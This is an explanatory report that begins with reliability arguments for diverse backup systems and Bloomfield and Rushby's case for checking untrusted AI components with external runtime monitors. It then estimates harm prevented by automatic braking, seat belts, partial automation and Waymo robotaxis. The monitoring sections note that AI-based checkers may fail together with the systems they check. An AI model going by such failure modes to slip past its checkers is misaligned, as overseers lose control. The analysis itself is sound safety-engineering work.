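Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, express such doubts as a single probability. They call a component "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure. This is stronger than meeting the specification, because the specification may be wrong. An assessor who has seen a proof, a careful specification and clean test results might put the chance of imperfection at 1%. Littlewood and Rushby think values from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁴ are credible, though they admit that nobody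 has much experience of assigning them. A single failure in the final tests refutes the claim of perfection, and the engineers then have to replace the component.

### A complex system with a simple backup

Their idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary one has about 100,000 lines of code, far too many for anyone to claim it has no faults, so its target was at most one failure per 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor has to shut down). The secondary one is hard-wired and much simpler.

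Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let pA be the chance that A fails on a given demand, and pB the chance that B is imperfect. The reactor is in danger only if A fails on that demand and B is imperfect, since a perfect B would always shut it down. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB

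The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether B has a flaw is fixed by its design. A difficult demand can make A fail but can't add a flaw to B, and knowing that B has a flaw somewhere doesn't help us predict whether A will fail on this particular demand.

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 demands. By the rule of three, testers would need 300,000 demands without a failure to show this by testing alone. With the proof of B, they need only about 3,000 such demands to establish A's failure rate.

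The bound averages over our uncertainty about whether B is perfect. There is a 99% chance that B is perfect and the reactor always shuts down, and a 1% chance that B is flawed and the backup may add no protection. If a manufacturer puts the same B into a million cars, any flaw would be in all of them.

### Why two learned systems are different

Suppose a car has two learned systems for detecting pedestrians, each of which misses one in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. Now suppose 1% of pedestrians appear in hard scenes, such as fog at dusk, and each system misses 10% of those pedestrians and no others. Each still misses one in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same pedestrian in 1% × 10% × 10% of cases, which is one in 10,000, or a hundred times as often as with independent errors.

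In general, the chance that both detectors fail is the product of their failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the same cases are hard for both. A second detector is still worth having, since it cuts misses tenfold in this example, but we can't calculate the reduction from the two failure rates alone.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a conventional program fail independently, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Two networks trained on similar data probably have at least as much in common as programs written by different people.

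Engineers also cannot easily rule out such a link by experiment. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, three versions vote on each output, and each version fails once in 10,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, the system would fail about three times in 100 million hours. Suppose two of them actually fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure, and the engineers would believe the system to be several hundred times more reliable than it is.

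### When both rest on the same mistake

A simple backup escapes the problem of hard cases, but a mistake that A and B have in common can still defeat it. Both may rely on one faulty sensor, for instance, or their designers may have worked from the same wrong requirement. Littlewood and Rushby let C be the chance of such a mistake and assume that the system then always fails. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

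If C is 10⁻⁵, the earlier bound doubles to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If C is 10⁻³, the bound rises to about 1.01 × 10⁻³. On the same assumptions, the bound for A alone would be about 2 × 10⁻³, so the backup only halves the risk instead of cutting it a hundredfold, as it had seemed to. In that case, a better proof of B would make almost no difference. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors never claim a value below 10⁻⁵ for common causes of failure, so in effect the overall bound can't go below 10⁻⁵ either.

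Littlewood and Rushby give a real example. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge of the pumps had calculated the right commands but couldn't send them. Another device was monitoring the fuel level independently, but the aircraft's warning system suppressed its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed, and one of them was still classed as healthy. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

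Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* that an assessor's beliefs about A and B may be linked even if the two have no fault in common. Someone who sees A fail in testing may wonder whether the developers understood the task, and so trust B less too. One remedy is to multiply the two claimed failure bounds and add the assessor's doubts about each. An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident of the same for pB, has doubts of 5% and 10%, and so can be at least 85% confident that the chance of joint failure is below 10⁻⁸.

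### Guarding AI from outside

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, want engineers to aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". Engineers would treat each trained component as an untrusted black box, check it from outside while it runs, and arrange the system so that no single failure causes an accident. Bloomfield and Rushby consider aligning opaque models (training them to behave as people intend) intractable. Training suppresses bad outputs, but they expect it to remain imperfect because a large language model has a huge number of defects that are each very rare. Such defects are hard to find by testing, which supports their view. A defect that appears once in ten million uses has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of a million uses.

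Bloomfield and Rushby's case is good for a system with a defined purpose, such as a car or a logistics program, because engineers can list the ways it could do harm. It is weaker for an AI agent that does general office work. They acknowledge that correct behaviour is hard to specify for such an agent and that the checker will often need AI itself. When it does, nobody could plausibly call the checker perfect, so the Littlewood-Rushby bound no longer applies, and someone has to measure how often the agent and its checker fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby sensibly want AI-based checkers to be different from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable, but demonstrating that reliability requires operating experience or testing.

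They also go beyond what the mathematics supports when they urge developers to stop trying to align models. Making the complex system ten times more reliable lowers the product pA × pB exactly as much as making the backup ten times less likely to be imperfect. Which to work on depends on which improvement takes fewer resources.

### Harms too rare to learn from

Exposure works well for harms that are frequent and easy to count. If a driverless fleet injures people as often as human drivers do, this will be clear within a few million miles, and its maker can then fix the problem. There is no such feedback for a catastrophe that has never happened. By the rule of three, 30 years without one shows only that the chance is below about 10% a year, and even that assumes the technology stays the same throughout. A good record on everyday harm is weak evidence about catastrophes unless the two have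 the same causes. Near misses and simulations can help, but simulations cover only scenarios that people have thought of.

A proof has the advantage of not requiring anyone to wait for accidents. But someone still has to specify what must not happen, and that specification seems much more likely to be wrong or incomplete for a catastrophe without precedent than for a reactor shutdown. C may then be far above 10⁻⁵. Even 10⁻⁵ per demand would be too high if the demands came every day and nobody could recover from the disaster.

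Bloomfield and Rushby agree that threats to humanity's existence would require massive assurance even if they are unlikely. But they call the current focus on such threats a distraction, largely because they thought in October 2025 that AI with real general intelligence was a long way off. That forecast is separate from their engineering argument, so anyone who expects such systems soon can accept the argument and conclude that massive assurance is needed now.

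## How much harm have automatic braking and similar car safeguards prevented?

Ordinary car crashes are common enough that researchers can measure a safeguard's effect by counting them. The largest count for automatic braking comes from PARTS, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. Nine carmakers listed the safety features on 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE, the non-profit that runs PARTS, matched these vehicles to police reports from 16 states and found that 7.7 million had been in crashes. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (January 2025) covers crashes of any severity. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025) uses the same data to look at injuries.

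### Comparing cars without knowing their mileage

PARTS had no mileage data, so it could not compare crashes per mile for cars with and without automatic braking. It instead used quasi-induced exposure, which estimates how much a group of cars is on the road from a second kind of crash that the feature shouldn't affect. PARTS compared crashes in which the car ran into the vehicle ahead with control crashes, in which another vehicle ran into the car from behind. Cars that spend more time in traffic get hit from behind more often, whether or not they have automatic braking.

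Suppose that cars without the feature hit the vehicle ahead 1,000 times and other vehicles hit them from behind 1,000 times. For cars with the feature, the numbers are 600 and 1,200. Then

effectiveness = 1 − (600 ÷ 1,200) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 1,000) = 50%

Comparing 600 with 1,000 would have given only 40%, because the cars with the feature were on the road more.

PARTS also adjusted for differences such as driver age, alcohol, weather and speed limit. Newer cars crash less for many reasons, and so few of them lack automatic braking that its effect is hard to isolate. For model years from 2020 on, PARTS therefore subtracted an estimate of the general improvement.

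The method would overstate the benefit if automatic braking made a car more likely to be hit from behind, which might happen when the car stops suddenly. The error is probably small. If automatic braking raised the number of such hits by 5%, a measured effectiveness of 49.1% would correspond to a true effectiveness of about 47%. Being hit from behind is a less suitable control for the lane features, because it tends to happen in traffic, while cars tend to run off fast rural roads.

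### What each feature achieved

The November report gives these reductions in the kind of crash each feature targets.

| Feature | Crashes of any severity | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking | 49.1% | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| Pedestrian braking | 8.5% | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Lane departure warning alone | not significant | not significant | not significant |
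| Warning and lane keeping | 5.3% | 9.2% | not significant |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centering | 4.4% | 10.6% | 12% |

For pedestrian braking, the first column covers only crashes with at least a possible injury, because police rarely learn of the others. For the lane features, the crashes are those in which a single vehicle leaves the road.

The result for automatic braking is precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.5% to 49.7%. Every car with the feature also had a forward collision warning, so the figure measures their combined effect. The systems have improved, with the reduction in crashes rising from 45.5% in model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6% in 2021 to 2023. They were less effective for older drivers, in bad weather and in full-size pickups. The January report found that, among vehicles with automatic braking, each 1,000-pound decrease in weight was associated with about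 4% fewer of these crashes.

The systems are less effective against serious and fatal injuries than against moderate ones. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems were not built to handle. It could not reliably estimate the effect on deaths alone because there were too few, and it plans a separate study using the national database of fatal crashes.

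The effect of pedestrian braking is much harder to judge because the estimates conflict. The 8.5% estimate has an interval of 3.6% to 13.2%, but an earlier IIHS study, which NHTSA cites in its braking rule, estimated a 25% to 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 27%.

A lane departure warning helps only if the driver reacts, whereas lane keeping steers the car back. Lane keeping had better results, as one would expect, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the data don't prove that the steering caused the difference. Drivers also use lane keeping less than the other features.

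PARTS data show only which features a car had when it left the factory, not whether they were on at the time of a crash. The 49.1% already includes the effect of any drivers turning automatic braking off, so it can still be multiplied by the share of cars that have the feature to estimate national totals. But it probably understates the benefit for someone who leaves the feature on. The data also can't separate the injuries that automatic braking prevented by avoiding a crash from those it prevented by making a crash milder.

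### From percentages to totals

Rear-end crashes made up 32.5% of all US crashes in 2019, 31.1% of those with injuries and only 7.1% of fatal ones, according to NHTSA's 2024 braking rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. The rear vehicle is a car or light truck in about 95% of the rear-end crashes with injuries, but in only about 70% of the fatal ones. Most of the rest involve heavier vehicles, which the PARTS results don't cover.

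Combining these shares with the crash totals in NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* gives a rough estimate of how many fatal crashes automatic braking prevented in 2023. Of the 37,654 fatal crashes that year, about 1,900 would have been rear-end crashes of the relevant kind. Automatic braking was on 28% of vehicles, so at 41.8% effectiveness it would have prevented 28% × 41.8% = 11.7% of the crashes of this kind that would otherwise have happened. The 1,900 are the remaining 88.3%, so about 2,150 would have happened without automatic braking, and it prevented about 250.

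| 2023 | All US crashes | Rear-end crashes by cars and light trucks | Crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any severity | 6.1 million | 1.9 million | about 300,000 |
| With injuries | 1.7 million | 500,000 | 80,000 to 90,000 |
| Fatal | 37,654 | 1,900 | about 250 |

The estimate for fatal crashes may be much too high. PARTS studied only two-vehicle crashes, and it is unclear how well the results apply to pile-ups. NHTSA used a far narrower target in its rule, counting only two-vehicle crashes in which one car or light truck, travelling straight ahead at less than about 90 mph, ran into another. Those crashes killed an average of 394 people a year between 2016 and 2019. With that target, the same calculation gives about 50 lives saved in 2023.

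In 2019, 4,069 pedestrians died after being hit by the front of a car or light truck. With pedestrian braking on about 21% of vehicles, the feature would save about 90 lives a year if it prevents 10% of such deaths, or about 230 if the higher IIHS estimate is right and applies to deaths. Both kinds of braking together may therefore have saved 140 to 490 lives in 2023, when 40,901 people died on US roads. That is at most about 1% of deaths, although automatic braking prevented hundreds of thousands of crashes.

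Most of the benefit is still to come, because most cars on the road in 2023 did not have automatic braking. If every car and light truck had it, systems as good as those PARTS studied would prevent about 1.1 million rear-end crashes a year, but fewer than 900 fatal crashes even with the wider target.

### What the federal braking rule would add

NHTSA estimates that its performance standard for automatic braking will save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, about 84% of them minor. Those numbers equal 0.9% of the traffic deaths and about 1% of the injuries in 2023. They cover only the extra benefit of making automatic braking better, because NHTSA assumed that all new cars would have it even without a performance standard.

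These figures are also lifetime totals for one model year's vehicles. The country would not save 362 lives in a single calendar year until vehicles that meet the standard had replaced nearly all the others, which takes decades.

Pedestrians account for 238 of the 362 lives saved in the forecast, but only 2,672 of the injuries prevented. About 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, so NHTSA requires cars to pass tests in darkness. The forecast therefore depends heavily on braking in low light, where 2025 models still had trouble. NHTSA expected 95% of new cars to need only better software. Automatic braking would remain as narrow a task as before, but much of the gain would have to come from recognizing people more reliably.

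The rule looks cheap if it works. NHTSA estimated its cost at $354 million a year, or $550,000 to $680,000 for each life saved, with injuries converted into an equivalent number of lives. The Department of Transportation considers a safety measure worthwhile at up to $11.6 million per life.

Carmakers have resisted the standard since NHTSA issued it in 2024. The industry's main trade group asked NHTSA to reconsider, got only small changes and went to court in January 2025 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The court paused the case the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed the delay to September 2031, with another year for small carmakers. NHTSA's administrator said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts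 the change.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objects to the delay, pointing out in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) that carmakers already had more than five years to comply and that 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because the voluntary pledge behind most of those systems called for tests at no more than 25 mph, and the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen at higher speeds. Based on NHTSA's figures, a two-year delay could lead to up to about 720 additional deaths over the lifetimes of the cars sold in those years. The number would be lower if many cars met the standard early or if carmakers could not have met it by 2029.

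### Seat belts and other older devices

Older and simpler devices have saved far more lives. NHTSA estimates that its vehicle safety standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths and 49 million injuries between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 deaths in 2019 alone. US road deaths that year totaled 36,355, so if the estimate is right, the toll would have been roughly twice as high without the standards.

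NHTSA published an earlier estimate in 2015, covering 1960 to 2012. Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* gives the total as 613,501 lives, of which seat belts saved more than 330,000, or about 54%. NHTSA credits frontal airbags with saving more than 50,000 lives since carmakers widely adopted them in the late 1980s. That would be roughly 6% of the 860,000, although the two figures cover different years.

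NHTSA's total also includes electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. It arrived much later than seat belts, so it has had less time to save lives. When NHTSA was only encouraging it through consumer ratings, it reached about 70% of new vehicles, and the agency cited this as a reason to require automatic braking.

Seat belts have prevented far more harm than automatic braking, partly because they have been in nearly every car for decades. Much of the rest of the difference comes from the share of deaths each safeguard can address. A belt only holds a person in the seat, but it does so in almost any kind of crash, whatever the cause, and people inside vehicles made up about 63% of those killed in 2023. Automatic braking has to recognize a particular kind of crash before it happens, and that kind causes few deaths. A safeguard can therefore be very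 narrow in what it does and still act on most of the harm.

These are modelled estimates, and NHTSA is judging its own work. Analysts use each device's measured effectiveness to calculate how many more people would have died without it. This assumes that people would have driven the same way in less safe cars, which may not be quite true. But the total is so large that only a very big error would change the comparison with automatic braking.

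The regulations deserve only part of the credit, because carmakers fitted some devices voluntarily. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, attribute 63% of the net benefits to NHTSA's requirements. They value the total benefits over the 52 years at $17.3 trillion, including prevented losses in quality of life, against costs of just over $1 trillion.

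### Partial automation in Nissans and BMWs

Automatic braking acts only in an emergency. Partial automation steers and controls speed whenever it is on, but a human must supervise it throughout. It usually combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, with lane centering. If handing more of the driving to the car were enough to prevent more crashes, cars with partial automation should crash less often than cars with only the emergency features.

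IIHS (2024) describes two studies of driver-assistance features on the same Nissan and BMW vehicles. In 2021 the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) compared insurance claims for versions with different features. Nissan Rogues with automatic braking and a collision warning had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles and property. Adaptive cruise control and ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, brought no further reduction. For BMWs and Minis, the emergency features cut these claims by 13%, or by 25% in vehicles that also had adaptive cruise control. BMW's partial automation brought no statistically significant further reduction.

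A real benefit might not show up in insurance claims, though. Many claims are for low-speed bumps, while drivers use partial automation mostly on fast roads, and only some of the time. If it were on for 20% of the relevant driving and halved crashes while it was on, total crashes would fall by only 10%.

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore looked at police reports from 17 states for 2013 to 2022, and only at the kinds of crash that partial automation might prevent. Compared with Rogues that had no crash-avoidance features, front-to-rear crashes were

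- 49% lower with automatic braking and a collision warning
- 54% lower with adaptive cruise control as well
- 62% lower with ProPILOT Assist.

On their face, these numbers favour partial automation. A reduction of 62% instead of 54% leaves 38 of every 100 crashes instead of 46, a further cut of about 17%. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist and lane departure prevention also had 44% fewer crashes in which the car left its lane.

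But when Cicchino split the crashes by type of road, the apparent benefit was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to turn the system on. Below 37 mph, its lane centering works only when the car is following another vehicle. If the system were preventing the crashes, the benefit should have been larger on freeways, so something else about these cars or their drivers was probably responsible.

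Better headlights may explain the differences in crash rates. Rogues of those years had poor headlights unless the buyer chose a premium package, and those with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones. The differences were largest in the dark, which fits this explanation. But headlights are unlikely to explain all of the differences, since IIHS has found that better ones cut single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%. People who pay for the premium package may also drive differently.

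In the BMWs, Cicchino could study only lane departures, because the cars with partial automation also had a better emergency braking system. She found no significant effect on either fast or slow roads. IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". A supervising driver may get bored or trust the system too much, which could offset some of the system's benefits.

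The vehicles in these studies were five to eleven years old, and newer systems may work better. The PARTS data run to model year 2023 and include cars with lane centering, the steering half of partial automation. Compared with cars that had no lane features, cars with lane centering had 4.4% fewer road-departure crashes, and cars with lane keeping but no centering had 5.3% fewer. There is therefore no sign that continuous steering prevents more of these crashes overall. Only the cars with lane centering had a statistically significant reduction in serious and fatal road-departure crashes, but the confidence interval runs from 1% to 21%. Partial automation may therefore help somewhat with the worst crashes, although the data don't show whether lane centering was on or whether it was working together with adaptive cruise control.

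## How much harm do driverless cars prevent, and which part of them prevents it?

Waymo's robotaxis provide most of the evidence on what happens when a machine does all of the driving. Partial automation can't provide it because it still needs a human supervisor. The robotaxis drove 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

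| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 55 fewer (95%) |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 357 fewer (82%) |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 841 fewer (82%) |

These figures count every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars have not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Instead, it has simulated its software in reconstructions of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but a simulation can only include what its designers know about a crash.

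### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and Waymo weights it by where its own cars drive. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so comparing Waymo's cars with the national average would mean little.

The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100. A robotaxi company records only its own car's miles and crash, so its rate should be compared with the human rate of crashed vehicles. The average crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so using the crash rate instead makes driverless cars look nearly twice as bad as they are.

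People don't report every crash to the police, while Waymo must report even minor ones to NHTSA. NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. The correction uses a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities. Without it, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from about 1,020 to about 690, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The figures for serious injuries and airbags don't include this correction.

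Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Human crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more late-night driving than the average car, the benchmark is too low and the real benefit is larger than estimated. Robotaxis also sometimes travel empty, with nobody inside to get hurt, but this does not seem to explain the reduction, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by the same 82%.

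The estimate of 841 injury crashes prevented also assumes that humans would otherwise have driven all 271.3 million miles. If a fifth of those miles replaced bus rides, walks or trips that nobody would have made, the estimate would be about 640. The benefit would disappear only if humans would have driven less than about 18% of the miles.

### Why an independent study found a smaller reduction

IIHS, the insurers' institute, published its own analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, in July 2026. It found that over about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than human drivers did. The rates were 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less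 often than human drivers* (2026).

Waymo accounted for unreported crashes by raising the human figure. IIHS researchers instead read the driverless companies' crash reports and removed crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. For example, they kept crashes in which an airbag deployed but not those in which someone complained of pain but left the scene. They kept only 22% of the 736 relevant reports, including 64 from Waymo cars with no human driver. Deciding which crashes to keep required judgment, but the researchers do not work for Waymo.

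IIHS's 68% reduction is lower than Waymo's 82% mostly because it includes crashes that only damage property. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes an early analysis of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, which also found a larger reduction in injury crashes (80%) than in police-reported crashes (55%). Driverless cars seem to be better at avoiding serious collisions than minor ones.

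The results for individual cities are further apart. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Part of this gap is probably because the IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property. Waymo's weighting may account for more, because it raises the human benchmark if the cars drive mostly in the most crash-prone parts of the city. The two studies also cover different software, since Waymo drove more than 80% of its miles after the IIHS study period ended.

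Both studies are effectively about Waymo, which reports its mileage voluntarily. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, a former competitor, but could not calculate a rate because companies don't have to report their mileage.

### Which crashes disappear

Waymo also sorts its injury crashes by type, so readers can see how many of the crashes it averted could have been prevented by automatic braking.

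| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Averted | Share of the 841 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 389 | 46% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 86 | 10% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 81 | 10% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 70 | 8% |
| Two vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 56 | 7% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 56 | 7% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 35 | 4% |
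| Secondary (after an earlier crash) | 55 | 23 | 32 | 4% |
| All others | 20 | 3 | 17 | 2% |

The types add up to 822, slightly less than the total. Front-to-rear crashes, the main target of automatic braking, make up only about a tenth of the injury crashes averted. Pedestrian braking targets another tenth. So about 80% of the averted crashes are of types that neither feature is designed to prevent, and nearly half are at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* supports this without using mileage. It compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars, and its results also point to especially large reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes.

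The front-to-rear row includes crashes in which another driver ran into the back of a Waymo car, which may be why Waymo's result looks weak. Every two-vehicle crash of this type has one car that hits and one that gets hit, so in the 169 expected crashes, human drivers would have hit the car ahead in about 85 and been hit from behind in the rest. Waymo's actual total was 88, which is what one would see if its cars almost never hit the vehicle ahead and other drivers hit them about as often as they hit anyone else.

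This is only an inference, because Waymo's table doesn't separate the two kinds, but older data fit it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board. The system rear-ended another vehicle only once in that period, in a simulation, after the other vehicle cut in and immediately braked.

The same reasoning gives a different answer for intersections, where a car can do more to avoid other drivers' mistakes than it can when it is about to be hit from behind. In a typical intersection crash, one driver breaks a rule, for instance by running a red light or failing to yield. So a car that always obeyed the rules but was otherwise an average driver should avoid about half of the 404 expected crashes. Waymo's cars avoided 96%, so they must also avoid most of the crashes that other drivers would have caused, perhaps by noticing early that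 someone is not going to stop, or just by entering intersections more cautiously.

### Compared with automatic braking

If an average human driver covered the same 271.3 million miles in a car with automatic braking, the feature would prevent about 42 of the 85 crashes in which a car hits the vehicle ahead, based on PARTS's finding that it prevents about half of such crashes. Pedestrian braking might prevent 8 to 25 of the 93 pedestrian crashes, depending on which estimate is right. Together that is 50 to 67 of the 1,020 injury crashes, a reduction of 5% to 7%, compared with 82% for Waymo. The comparison is rough, partly because some cars in the human benchmark already have automatic braking. Waymo's more generous estimate is that automatic braking halves a kind of crash that accounts for about a quarter of the total, a reduction of about 12%. By either estimate, the driverless car prevents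 far more injury crashes per mile.

The study of insurance claims supports the same conclusion. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than the newest human-driven cars and 92% fewer than human drivers overall. Its rate was therefore 10% of the newest cars' rate and 8% of the overall rate, which means that drivers of the newest cars had about 20% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Some of that 20% is probably due to who buys new cars. The comparison is useful because it compares driverless cars with the whole package of modern safety features, not just automatic braking.

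In total, however, automatic braking has prevented far more injury crashes than Waymo's driverless cars. It prevented an estimated 80,000 to 90,000 in the US in 2023 alone, because it was on more than a quarter of all vehicles. That is about a hundred times the 841 that Waymo has averted in its entire driverless history.

Driverless cars could close this gap by doing a small share of US driving. Waymo's cars avert about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles. Neither this figure nor the estimate for automatic braking is corrected for unreported crashes. At that rate, Waymo's cars would need to drive about 45 billion miles a year, or 1.4% of all US driving, to prevent 85,000 injury crashes. Most American roads have fewer crashes per mile than the streets where Waymo operates, so the share would be nearer 4% if the cars drove everywhere. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability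 Under Operational Design Domain Shift* puts Waymo's total at the end of 2025 at 170.7 million miles, which implies that its cars drove roughly 100 million in the first half of 2026. The company would have to grow more than 200-fold to reach 45 billion a year.

This also assumes that the cars would do as well in new places. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities where Waymo now operates get little or no snow. The cars are also untested on rural roads at night, where many fatal crashes happen.

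### Inside the Waymo car

Crash data can show how much harm the whole car prevents, but not which part prevents it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a learned driving system with three main parts. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data to locate objects quickly and precisely. A slower vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, it can prompt the car to turn around when a vehicle is on fire ahead, even if the lane is clear. A decoder then uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate a path for the car.

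The validation layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. It has the same role as the monitor in Simplex, but a Simplex monitor is simple enough for engineers to verify, while Waymo says its AI-based layer incorporates reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Waymo also describes the layer as independent, but the learned driver's decoder produces signals for validating paths, so an error in the learned driver's perception might cause an error in the layer too. The layer therefore probably can't be verified as a whole, despite its narrow job, even if some of its checks can be.

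The layer also doesn't catch every breach of the rules. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reports that federal regulators were investigating numerous cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Either the layer did not check for this, or it had the wrong information about the bus.

Other things besides the learned driver and the layer may also prevent harm. Waymo's cars follow the speed limit and never drive drunk or look at a phone. Narrow safeguards such as a speed limiter or an alcohol lock could give a human-driven car some of the same protection. Waymo's cars also have lidar, detailed maps and remote staff who can advise them in confusing situations. Before each major change, the company applies the twelve readiness tests described in Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, so it may catch some dangerous behaviour before the software reaches the road. Every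 Waymo car has all of these, so its crash record can't show how much each one contributes.

### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Carmakers and robotaxi companies disagree about how much structure a learned driver needs. In a pure end-to-end system, one neural network takes in raw sensor data and outputs steering and speed commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that the company tried such systems but they "are not able to meet our safety bar". He compares their mistakes to language models' hallucinations, though mistakes are worse in a car because a crash can't be undone.

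If true, this would be the best evidence that the validation layer matters, since Waymo has tested both designs and has every reason to want the cheaper one if it works. But Waymo gains commercially if regulators and the public believe the claim. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favor its long head start and are harder for newer competitors to meet. Axios reports no test results for the claim, so outsiders can't tell how far the end-to-end systems fell short, or whether they failed because they lacked a validation layer or for some other reason, such as misjudging distance.

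Tesla and Wayve, a British self-driving company, make the opposite case, for reasons set out in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, says that Tesla's older, modular software was easier to debug, but that engineers found it very hard to express human values in code. Wayve argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities. Both companies also cite the "bitter lesson", the observation that simple AI designs with more data and computing power have often beaten designs that rely on human expertise.

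These are good arguments for learning to drive from data, but weaker arguments against a separate check, because a company can train one large network and still have another system inspect its output. The companies' designs may also be more similar than their marketing suggests. Waymo trains its three modules together, using errors in the final path to correct all of them, so its learned driver is end-to-end in that sense. Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI couldn't find details of how it works, but expects that Wayve will need components that are easier to test as it prepares to sell its system, if it doesn't have them already.

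### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxis have driven too little to provide a natural experiment on the company's approach, which uses cameras without lidar and favors an end-to-end design. In July 2026 Tesla said that its cars had covered more than 380,000 miles without a safety monitor on board and had "zero notable incidents" (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the end of September the total had risen to nearly 2 million miles, less than 1% of Waymo's.

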